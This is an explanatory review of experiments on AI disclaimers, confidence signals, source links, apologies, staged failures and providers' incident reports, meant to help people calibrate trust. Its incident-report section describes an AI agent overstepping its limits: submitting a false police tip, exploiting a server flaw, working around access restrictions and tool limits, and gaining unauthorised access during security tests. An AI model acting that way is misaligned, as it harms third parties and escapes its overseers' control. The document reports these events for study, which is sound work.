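Besides logging clicks, such a study would need experts to audit a random sample of outputs to estimate the error rate, and users to report which errors they had noticed. If 1,000 people each asked 20 questions every working day, a tool with a 1 percent error rate would make about 200 errors a day. If users noticed a fifth of them, researchers would have 40 noticed errors a day, and could track how each person checked the tool's answers for months afterwards. Providers' incident reports could add the dates of faults that affected many users at once.

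## Tests of warnings and confidence signals given with an answer

A provider usually knows more about its tool's errors than any one user does, and it can share that knowledge in several ways. For the wholesaler who uses an AI tool to draft price quotes, a standing disclaimer under every quote would say that the tool can make mistakes. A statement of weak points might warn her that most errors occur in quotes with bulk discounts. A confidence signal would mark some quotes as doubtful and others as safe. A prompt to decide first would make her estimate the price before showing her the tool's figure.

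The disclaimer could raise her estimate of the overall error rate or remind her to check when she is in a hurry. But it appears under every quote, right or wrong, so it cannot help her choose which ones to check. A list of weak points can help her choose if she recognises which quotes are risky. A confidence signal indicates which quotes to check, so its usefulness depends on its accuracy. She learns nothing about the tool from the prompt, but it gives her a figure of her own to compare with the tool's, so she should notice a missing zero.

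A good test of a warning or confidence signal has to count separately how many wrong answers people accept and how many right ones they reject. A warning that makes people suspicious of everything will lead them to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones. That can be helpful overall when half of the answers are wrong, as in many of these experiments, but harmful when only 5 in 1,000 are.

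### "Can make mistakes"

*Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on AI in legal practice, quotes the small notice then at the bottom of ChatGPT's window: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." The article expresses doubt that the notice is enough to prevent overreliance, and most of the experiments support that doubt.

In *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents*, Metzger, Miller and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of a disclaimer and a chatbot's style. Reading about the chatbot's limitations beforehand did not change people's attitudes to its output, but an authoritative style made them trust the output more, possibly because they read the disclaimer only once but encountered the style in every sentence.

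Making a disclaimer more prominent may not help much either. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) varied the position of disclaimers in paragraphs of advice. Readers generally found the paragraphs credible anyway. They reported being influenced most by a bold disclaimer at the end, but the differences between positions could easily be due to chance.

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a stronger warning over a much longer task. Their 131 participants sorted 216 images, either into real photographs and AI-generated fakes or into two types of abstract shape, with advice from what they believed was an AI. The accuracy of the advice was about 90 percent for the first 72 images, fell to 75, then 60, then 45 percent over the next 72, and returned to 90 percent for the last 72. All participants were told beforehand that the AI was good at the task but could make errors.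 Half were also told that people can often sense such errors, and were told to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

This extra instruction made almost no difference. The cautioned group accepted 44.2 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 46.0 percent in the other group, and rejected 14.9 percent of the right advice, compared with 14.1 percent. The instruction seemed to help in only one of the experiment's four versions. But both groups knew that the AI could err, so the experiment compared a strong warning with a mild one, and a mild warning might still be better than none.

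Participants noticed when the advice got worse. Their trust hardly changed after the first 24 images at 75 percent accuracy, but it had fallen by the end of the period of worse advice and did not recover afterwards. (According to the paper's abstract, trust rose, but its results and discussion report a fall.) Their accuracy with the AI's help still returned to its earlier level, which suggests they went back to using the advice much as before.

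A disclaimer may work better if it stays on the screen. Peters and Scharlau cite an earlier study by Jessica Bo and other colleagues, in which a continuous disclaimer reduced students' overreliance on a chatbot. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) then compared a disclaimer with two other interventions. The 400 participants answered two difficult reasoning questions from an American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers randomly chose whether the advice was good or bad.

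In general, the interventions made people rely less on bad advice, but also less on good advice. Only the disclaimer helped people choose better when to rely on the model, and only on the reasoning questions. So a visible reminder can help someone who is working on a hard problem and has just read the reminder for the first time. Helping someone who is reading their thousandth answer from a familiar chatbot would be much harder.

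### Explaining where a tool goes wrong

Telling people about a tool's weak points carries a different risk, because it may reassure them. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from an automated aid. Students who saw the aid make errors came to distrust it even when it was reliable, unless they had learned that it might err because shadows can resemble a human shape. Knowing this increased both trust and reliance, even when neither was warranted.

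The explanation gave students a reason to excuse an error but no information about how often to expect one. If the wholesaler's tool is right 99.5 percent of the time, such an explanation could stop her from abandoning it over one missing zero. If the tool is mediocre, the same explanation could keep her relying on bad quotes. Providers also have an interest in choosing explanations that make errors sound harmless.

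A more useful statement would give the rate of each kind of error. Suppose a legal tool invented one case name in 5,000 but got one quotation in 50 wrong. A lawyer short of time would then know to check the quotations. The plant simulations give some reason to think this would help, since operators coped better with constant faults than with unpredictable ones. But Dzindolet and colleagues' result suggests that people may remember the reassurance and forget the rates, so providers should measure what users check after reading such a statement.

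### Confidence signals

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of confidence signals in *When Should I Trust This?*. They showed each of 5,151 American adults one question and a chatbot's answer. The question was about caring for a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and some answers were wrong. Most participants also saw a signal of high or low confidence, given as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a separate speech bubble or a phrase in the answer. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

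People rated answers labeled high-confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and answers labeled low-confidence 3.62. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by practically the same amount, at 3.77 and 3.62. The label therefore affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did, even though it contained no information about the answer.

Participants then learned whether the answer was right. Trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale after a correct answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one, and the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference. Trust fell slightly more after errors shown with high confidence, as it did after confident errors in the betting game. The larger fall may be partly because the high-confidence signals had already raised trust, so it had further to fall.

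Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest that people also disagree about what a confidence score means. Some took it to be the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". A score of 85 percent could lead that user to skip a check that was still needed.

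*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) measured what people did with several answers, whereas Warren and colleagues measured opinions of a single one. In the experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look anything up. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. In one group, half the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, the wording was impersonal, as in "It's not clear, but".

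People who saw answers with first-person hedges answered 73 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 64 percent for people who saw the same answers without hedges. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that could have been chance. People with no AI did best, at 74 percent, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time. The first-person hedges also made people less inclined to use the system in future.

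In an exploratory analysis of the first-person group, people accepted 48 percent of wrong answers with a hedge and 56 percent of those without one. They also rejected 11 percent of right answers with a hedge and 8 percent of those without one. The hedges appeared at random, so a tool that hedged mainly when it was wrong could lead people to accept fewer wrong answers and reject fewer right ones.

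Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how much the accuracy of a confidence signal matters. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answers, half of which were wrong, marked with high, medium or low confidence. On puzzles where the marks were accurate, with high confidence on right answers and low confidence on wrong ones, participants' final answers were correct 20 percentage points more often than their first answers. On puzzles where the marks were reversed, the gain was only 2 points.

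Misleading confidence marks did harm whether they were too high or too low. People who had solved a puzzle correctly were more likely to give up their answer when the AI's wrong answer was marked high-confidence. People who had got a puzzle wrong mostly corrected their mistake when the AI's right answer was marked high-confidence, but mostly stuck to it when the mark was low.

This is fairly strong evidence that a bad confidence signal can keep people from benefiting from a tool's good advice. It is weaker evidence that a good signal helps, because nobody solved the puzzles with unmarked advice. The advice on each puzzle also had the same mark for every participant, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

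### When most flags are false alarms

Even an accurate signal will produce many false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose the wholesaler's tool drafts 1,000 quotes, 5 of them wrong, and flags 4 of the wrong quotes and 40 correct ones. It catches 80 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 4 percent of the correct quotes, but only 4 of its 44 flags, or 1 in 11, mark an error.

At twenty quotes a day, the owner will see a flag on most working days, but only about one flag every two and a half weeks will mark a real error. There is a 39 percent chance that her first ten flags will all be false alarms. By then she may have learned to ignore them, which engineers call the cry-wolf effect. People in the gambling experiments similarly learned to act as if a rare loss would not happen.

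Ignoring the flags would be expensive for her. The table uses the same costs as before: $3 for a check that catches 80 percent of errors, $500 for an undetected error, and $30 for writing a quote herself. It omits the small cost of correcting the errors she finds.

| What the owner does with 1,000 quotes | Cost of her time | Errors that reach customers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks none | $0 | 5 | $2,500 |
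| Checks all of them | $3,000 | 1 | $3,500 |
| Checks the 44 flagged quotes | $132 | 1.8 on average | $1,032 |
| Rewrites the 44 flagged quotes without error | $1,320 | 1 | $1,820 |

Checking the flagged quotes is by far the cheapest policy. Each check saves about $36 on average, even though ten out of eleven find no error. A provider could tell users the error rates in advance, for example by labelling the flag "1 in 11 of these is wrong, compared with 1 in 1,000 of the rest". Users who expect ten false alarms for every real one have less reason to conclude that the flag is broken.

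The fifth error has no flag. Only about 0.1 percent of unflagged quotes are wrong, so the owner is right to trust them more than she did before, and checking one would save her only 42 cents on average. If an error cost $5,000, the same check would save about $4.20, and she should check the unflagged quotes too. But she may wrongly treat a missing flag as proof that somebody has verified the quote.

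The medical experiment shows little sign of this. People accepted 67 percent of the wrong answers when the AI never hedged. When it hedged on half of its answers, they accepted 56 percent of the unhedged wrong answers in the first-person group and 67 percent in the impersonal group. But when half of all answers lack a hedge, its absence is not very reassuring. A missing flag may be much more reassuring when 96 percent of quotes have no flag and nearly all of those are fine.

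The example also shows why results from experiments in which the tool is often wrong can mislead. In the impersonal group, a hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about 15 percentage points and increased rejection of right ones by about 12. Because there were equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the hedge prevented more errors than it added rejections of right answers. If the owner reacted to her 44 flags in the same way, without checking, she would avoid 0.6 errors and reject 4.7 more correct quotes, or nearly eight for each error avoided. A flag on a reliable tool is therefore useful mainly as a reason to check an answer rather than reject it outright.

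### Giving people something to check against

A link to a source makes it easier to check whether an answer is right. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a language model that was wrong on half of them. Each of the model's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

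Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which few other disclosures do. The table compares these results with those for warnings and hedges.

| Disclosure | Share of AI answers that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted: without it → with it | Right answers rejected: without it → with it |
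|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to stay cautious (Peters and Scharlau) | About 20% | 46% → 44% | 14% → 15% |
| "I'm not sure, but" (Kim and colleagues, 2024) | 50% | 56% → 48% | 8% → 11% |
| "It's not clear, but" (Kim and colleagues, 2024) | 50% | 67% → 52% | 5% → 17% |
| Links added to a bare answer (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | 50% | 78% → 68% | 33% → 27% |
| Links added to an explained answer (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | 50% | 83% → 77% | 22% → 20% |

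Rows from different experiments are only roughly comparable because the tasks differed in difficulty. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose trivia questions that most people get wrong, so many participants would have agreed with the wrong answers anyway.

The benefit of links is also smaller than it could be, because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. Some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. The links in the experiment were real and relevant, but chatbots sometimes misrepresent or invent their sources, so trusting an answer because it has links is risky elsewhere. The Washington lawyer's brief, for example, was full of faulty citations.

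Contradictions in an explanation also helped people reject wrong answers, but most people still accepted them. Three of the twelve wrong answers with explanations contained a contradiction. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70 percent of the contradictory answers, compared with 83 percent of wrong answers with consistent explanations.

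Showing the evidence next to the advice may work better than linking to it. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, describes experiments on a first failure after a run of perfect performance. The 48 participants had experience of air traffic control and used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks without an error, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would bring two aircraft too close together. Half also had a display of the aircraft's altitudes, which their normal radar picture did not show well.

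The first failure badly hurt performance among those without the extra display and did much less damage among those with it. The display also slightly improved performance when the aid was right. It put the facts that would expose a bad recommendation where a controller could see them at a glance, without a warning or a confidence score. The nearest equivalent in a chatbot would be to print the relevant passage beside each claim, and the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred such excerpts to plain links. A reader still has to compare the passage with the claim, and some of the life-support students missed a contradiction that was right in front of them.

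### Deciding before seeing the answer

Forcing people to think before they accept an answer can also reduce overreliance. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this approach with 199 people. In one design, people had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. In others, they had to wait for it or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that helped most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, though earlier experiments suggest that they are already less easily misled.

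Bo and colleagues tried a related method, in which the model gave guidance without stating its answer, so people had to work it out. This helped people stick to their own judgement when the advice was worse, on both the reasoning questions and the jars, but it also took them significantly longer. All participants in this experiment and the logic puzzle experiment had first answered alone, so neither shows the separate effect of answering first. Answering first could even do harm if people become attached to their answer and reject a better one.

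The error rate determines whether the effort is worthwhile. If a rough estimate takes $1 of the owner's time, estimating all 1,000 quotes costs $1,000. At $500 an error, she has to catch more than two of the five errors to save money. She could easily spot a missing zero this way, but not a price 3 percent too low. If the tool flagged doubtful quotes, she could estimate only those 44, for $44.

### Do warnings wear off?

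None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether a warning keeps working for weeks. Warren and colleagues showed each person one answer. Bo and colleagues asked four questions, Kim and colleagues asked eight in each of their two experiments, and Fregosi and colleagues asked twenty. Peters and Scharlau's participants received advice on 216 images, but the instruction to be cautious had no clear effect at the start, so the experiment could not show whether such an effect fades.

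The best hint that users stop noticing repeated warnings comes from Anthropic's coding agent, whose testers were much less likely to refuse a dangerous command after they had seen dozens of permission prompts. Users could stop noticing a disclaimer even faster, because it doesn't require a click as a permission prompt does. However, nothing marked the dangerous command as different from the harmless ones before it, whereas a flag that appears on one answer in 23 at least changes what is on the screen.

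Providers could easily measure whether users keep responding to a flag. They could show it to a random half of users for three months and record how often people open the source or edit the answer when it appears. If that rate fell from 60 percent in the first week to 10 percent in the twelfth, the provider would know that the flag had largely stopped working before users complained.

### What chat tools do now

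The main chat tools rely mostly on general disclaimers and links to sources. Warren and colleagues describe links as common in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The evidence for general disclaimers is weak, although they are easy to add and may help new users who don't know that answers can be made up. The evidence for links is better, but chatbots usually combine them with a fluent explanation. In the experiment with factual questions, people accepted 77 percent of wrong answers that came with both links and an explanation, about the same as the 78 percent they accepted when the model gave only the answer. The combination did raise acceptance of right answers, from 67 to 80 percent.

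In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 79 percent said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice. But few asked for a confidence rating, and only 14 people said they always verified the chatbot's answers.

The tests support showing the supporting passage beside a claim, because this makes checking quicker whether or not the tool can detect its own errors. Confidence signals are worth adding only if the provider has confirmed that low-confidence answers are wrong more often. Prompts to check an answer are most justified where an error would be serious or impossible to undo, such as in a drug dose or a court filing, because people dislike them and they slow users down even when the answer is correct.

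## Tests of notices, apologies and planned failures

A provider can also send users a message after a failure, or deliberately show them failures before a real one does harm. Psychologists call messages meant to restore trust *trust repair*, and usually count them as successful if trust rises again. Whether trust should rise depends on how the tool has changed since the failure.

Suppose the wholesaler's tool leaves a zero off a price after 200 correct quotes, and the provider apologises. Her estimate of the error rate has risen to about 1 percent, so she should check her next 64 quotes. If the provider has found and fixed the fault, telling her so lets her stop sooner. An apology without a repair is no evidence about the next quote, and if it restores her trust, it leaves her worse off than no apology because she stops checking too early.

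An ideal experiment would repair the tool for half of the participants and send the message to half of each group. A good message would raise trust in the repaired tool without changing trust in the broken one. Neither of the two experiments with the most detailed results used this design, but both show how much messages can change trust.

### Apologies, promises and updates

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, studied people who often could not tell whether the AI was right. The 300 participants each saw 30 images, of either shapes or animals, and judged without feedback whether a simulated AI had named each one correctly. Half of the images were familiar, such as a rectangle or a cat. The other half were invented shapes or obscure animals such as the markhor, and participants' judgements of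 the AI's answers for these were no better than chance.

The AI was right 80 percent of the time for the first ten images, 20 percent for the next ten and 80 percent for the last ten. Just before the last ten, four groups each saw a different message from the AI, in which it apologised, denied being at fault, promised to do better or announced that its model had been updated. A fifth group saw no message. The table shows how each message changed final trust on a seven-point scale compared with no message, after statistical adjustment.

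| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The AI performed identically for all five groups, so these differences came only from what the groups were told. Trust had fallen by about 0.7 points when the AI's accuracy dropped from 80 to 20 percent, and the announcement of an update raised it by about as much. This left trust higher than at the start, although the AI was no better. The apology's smaller benefit is less certain, because Pareek and colleagues report a significant advantage for it only over the denial.

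Some of the extra trust was reasonable, because the AI had improved and people without a message had to work this out from a few familiar images. But the announced update was fictitious, and the researchers added a six-second pause to make it more convincing. A provider could make a similar announcement about a tool it had not improved, and users who cannot judge the answers would be slow to find out. The experiment doesn't show how slow, because the AI always improved after a message.

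The odds that participants would accept the AI's answer about an unfamiliar image were about 1.6 times as high when it had just named a familiar one correctly. Using a tool's answers to familiar questions to judge its answers to unfamiliar ones works if the tool is equally reliable on both, which generative AI often isn't.

The best-known kind of repair is an apology with some show of regret. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, tested such an apology with 30 students and a four-legged robot. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted the remaining bricks in the other. In each task it succeeded, then failed, then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

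| Average trust (0–100) | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After the success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the sad face and apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause for reflection | 65.2 | 61.0 |

After the apology, participants regained 44 percent of their lost trust in the first task and 38 percent in the second. The robot had done nothing to show that it would do better next time, so by the standard of calibrated trust, this recovery was unwarranted. Every participant got the apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without it as their annoyance faded. The comparison of repair strategies by Martell and colleagues had the same limitation.

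The separate questionnaire items are a little more reassuring. Ratings of the robot's warmth and communication returned to the high 70s, while ratings of its competence rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. There is no harm in people liking a robot better after it apologises, but the ten-point rise in its competence rating is harder to justify.

### When an acknowledgement is useful

Users learn something from an acknowledgement if it shows that the machine has detected its own mistake. In the puzzle experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues, some robots carried on after a failure without acknowledging it. Others apologised, warned that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix it if necessary. A third group named the fault and, if they had misplaced or dropped a piece, corrected it. People rated both groups that acknowledged failures higher than the group that did not.

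The vaguer message is more interesting for generative AI because it prompts users to check an answer without stating the correct one. But like any flag, it may make users too confident in unflagged answers.

Chatbots usually apologise only when a user objects, and the user may be wrong. Hill, Owen and Hough (2026), in *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes*, wrote instructions for how a chatbot should recover from an error, and tested them by objecting to its answers whether or not they contained a mistake. Other language models scored the replies on qualities such as reassurance, explanation and tone. The instructions raised the average score from 48.9 to 76.7 percent. No people took part, and none of the nine scores measured whether a user should trust the chatbot afterwards. A chatbot could score well by apologising warmly for a correct answer, which would teach the user to distrust it for no reason.

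*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises research in which apologies, explanations and promises lost their power to restore trust as failures accumulated. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment with several failures in a row, in which none of four strategies brought trust back to its original level. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study by Nesset and others in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had made no comment.

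This is good for calibration, since apologies should not restore trust in a tool that keeps failing. But it offers little protection when failures are rare, because a user who sees one error every few months may find each apology as convincing as the last.

An explanation might make an apology more informative. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of the subject, found some support for adding one but no consensus. The studies it describes mostly test whether the explanation reduces distrust. For the wholesaler, an explanation is useful if it changes what she checks. If the missing zero came from a currency conversion fault, she could check only her foreign quotes.

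### Failures staged in training

Training can prepare people for a first failure before they come to depend on a tool. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, using the life-support simulation and its diagnostic aid.

All the students learned during training that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, it worked perfectly throughout training. For the rest, it failed to sound the alarm for two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected.

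In the test that followed, the aid dealt correctly with nine faults and then missed the tenth.

| Failure during the test | Only told that the aid could fail | Had also experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm: students who did not react in time | 80% | 18% |
| Second missed alarm: students who did not react in time | 22% | 18% |

The warning alone was much less effective than experience of missed alarms. Students who had experienced them also checked the system more often when nothing seemed wrong, opening about 19 readings a minute compared with 14.

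By the second missed alarm, the other students did nearly as well as the first group. They had apparently learned from one real failure what the first group had learned in training, but by then most of them had let conditions in the capsule become critical. Staging a failure is useful because people can learn the same lesson without anyone getting hurt.

However, experiencing missed alarms taught students only to watch for missed alarms. At the end of the test, the aid sounded the alarm but gave the wrong cause. About 74 percent of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, with hardly any difference between the groups. Earlier in the test, both groups had opened only about 60 percent of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis.

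Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had found the reverse. They staged wrong diagnoses during training, and their participants then checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system any more closely when there was no alarm. Both experiments had only about a dozen people in each group, so they could have missed a modest spillover from one kind of checking to the other. But each found an effect only in the kind of checking that the training had targeted, which makes the pattern more convincing than either result alone.

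In the betting game, by contrast, confident errors about one subject reduced people's bets on another. Both results may be right, since someone can distrust a whole tool and still check only the part that failed. A lawyer who has seen an AI tool invent a case will probably search for every case name from then on. That would have caught one of the nine faulty citations in the Washington brief. A law firm that stages failures should therefore include a false quotation, a real case that does not support the point and the omission of an important precedent.

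Such training can also mislead people about how often a tool fails. The students' aid missed a fifth of the practice faults. If a firm plants errors in a fifth of its exercises, and the real tool errs once in 500 answers, trainees will overestimate the risk a hundredfold unless somebody tells them the true rate. It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. The test took 100 minutes, and the later life-support experiment, which found a lasting effect from an early failure, covered only two hours.

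### Test errors during real work

Airport security continues the lesson on the job with a method called *threat image projection*. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, a message reveals that it was fictional, and if they let the bag pass, a message reveals that they missed it. Screeners therefore see threats much more often than they otherwise would and get immediate feedback. Supervisors get a record of how many each screener catches.

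The effect of this on the detection of real bombs is almost impossible to measure, because hardly any bags contain one. The laboratory evidence is encouraging but indirect. After the experiment in which volunteers missed 30 percent of rare targets, Wolfe and other colleagues tried several remedies, most of which failed. In 2007 they reported that short bursts of images with many targets, and feedback on every answer, helped people miss fewer targets when these became rare again. People had become more willing to report a target, not better at seeing one, so this kind of gain tends to bring more false alarms.

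At an airport, a false alarm means another bag to search by hand. Each fake threat also holds up the queue while the screener checks the bag again with the fake image removed. The images need replacing regularly, because screeners can learn to recognise old ones or notice small signs that the software added them, which would raise their scores without improving safety.

A hospital that uses AI to draft discharge letters could similarly plant errors in, say, 20 of every 1,000 letters and reveal each one before the letter goes out. If a doctor caught 15 of the 20, she would probably catch between half and nine tenths of such errors in general. The software would have to stop every planted error she missed, since letting one reach a patient would be worse than having no test.

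Test errors could be a mistake for the wholesaler. Her tool makes 5 errors in 1,000 quotes, and checking every quote costs $3,000 but saves only $2,000. If her provider added 20 test errors, there would be four for every real one, and she might conclude that checking every quote was worthwhile. Test errors therefore suit tasks where people ought to check every output but have trouble keeping it up. Even then, users need to see the real error rate separately from the rate of test errors.

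No published trial seems to have shown that people catch more real errors after receiving test errors in their everyday AI output and learning of each one. The closest is Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command, which measured how many testers refused the command but not whether the others became more careful after learning of their mistake. The puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave give some reason for hope, since people who received feedback and rewards rejected twice as many of the chatbot's wrong answers. A trial would need to check whether people also catch kinds of errors that were not in the test, because the students in the capsule experiment learned only about the failures they had encountered.

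### Public incident reports

Providers also publish reports of failures that most users never saw. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police site, it filled in a form suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about this until the company told them in October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam.

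Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reported the police's complaint that they had not heard about the tip for months. An affected organisation needs prompt notice so that it can undo any harm. If the tip had reached a detective, the detective could have wasted a good deal of work on it during the 81-day delay. Users also need prompt notice so that they know to check what their own agents have done. In 81 days, a business whose agent submitted ten forms every working day would have sent about 570.

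Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorted such incidents into four groups. Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, run commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on one of its tools. The company described the real-world impact as minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

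Leaving out the names matters little to an ordinary user. Someone who lets an agent browse the web needs to know what kind of task went wrong, and the four groups are a good start. But a list of failures does not show how often they happen, so a reader could take it as evidence of a constant danger or of a few freak events.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard it is to state a frequency fairly. It describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems during security tests. The company found three of them in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of one in 47,000. The fourth was in transcripts that the search had overlooked. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious, so the four cases amount to one in 120 million.

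The second rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first, mainly because it counts a huge number of tasks unlike the ones that went wrong. The first is more useful to someone running security tests, but neither is much use to someone drafting letters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a much higher rate. The model went beyond the scope of a test by the UK AI Security Institute in 9 of 43 runs, with internet access and without its usual security safeguards. A reader who remembered only "one in five" would badly overestimate the risk in everyday use.

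A useful notice therefore has to give the failure rate for a particular kind of task and explain what users should do about those failures. The table gives an example with invented figures.

| What users need to know | Example |
|---|---|
| The failure | The agent submitted web forms that users had asked it only to fill in |
| How often | 12 times in 40,000 such tasks, between 1 July and 31 August |
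| Tasks affected | Browsing tasks that involve forms, but not ordinary chat |
| What to check | Any forms the agent completed between those dates, and every new form before it goes out |

Providers also tend to announce their fixes. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That protects outsiders from the company's tests but changes nothing for customers whose own agents use the web. Fortune also reports that Anthropic was modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely. This is more relevant to customers, but announcing it is similar to the update announcement that raised trust so much in the image experiment. Users would have better grounds for trust if the company published the failure rate before and after the change.

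OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September 2026, according to Fortune. Such counts are a bad way to compare providers, because a company that searches harder and publishes more will look worse than one that keeps quiet. Users who judge tools by their reported incidents may therefore move to a provider that discloses less.

No study appears to have measured whether incident reports change how much users check, or whether they check the right things. The indirect evidence is discouraging. Lawyers have kept filing invented citations despite the publicity, and four fifths of the students who had only heard a general warning that their aid could fail did not notice the first time its alarm failed to sound. A notice that names the task, the dates and what to check might work better.

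A provider could test such a notice by sending it to a random half of the users it concerns. If they checked more forms than the other half, but no more of anything else, the notice would have improved their calibration. If they checked everything more often for a week and then returned to their old habits, it would only have alarmed them.
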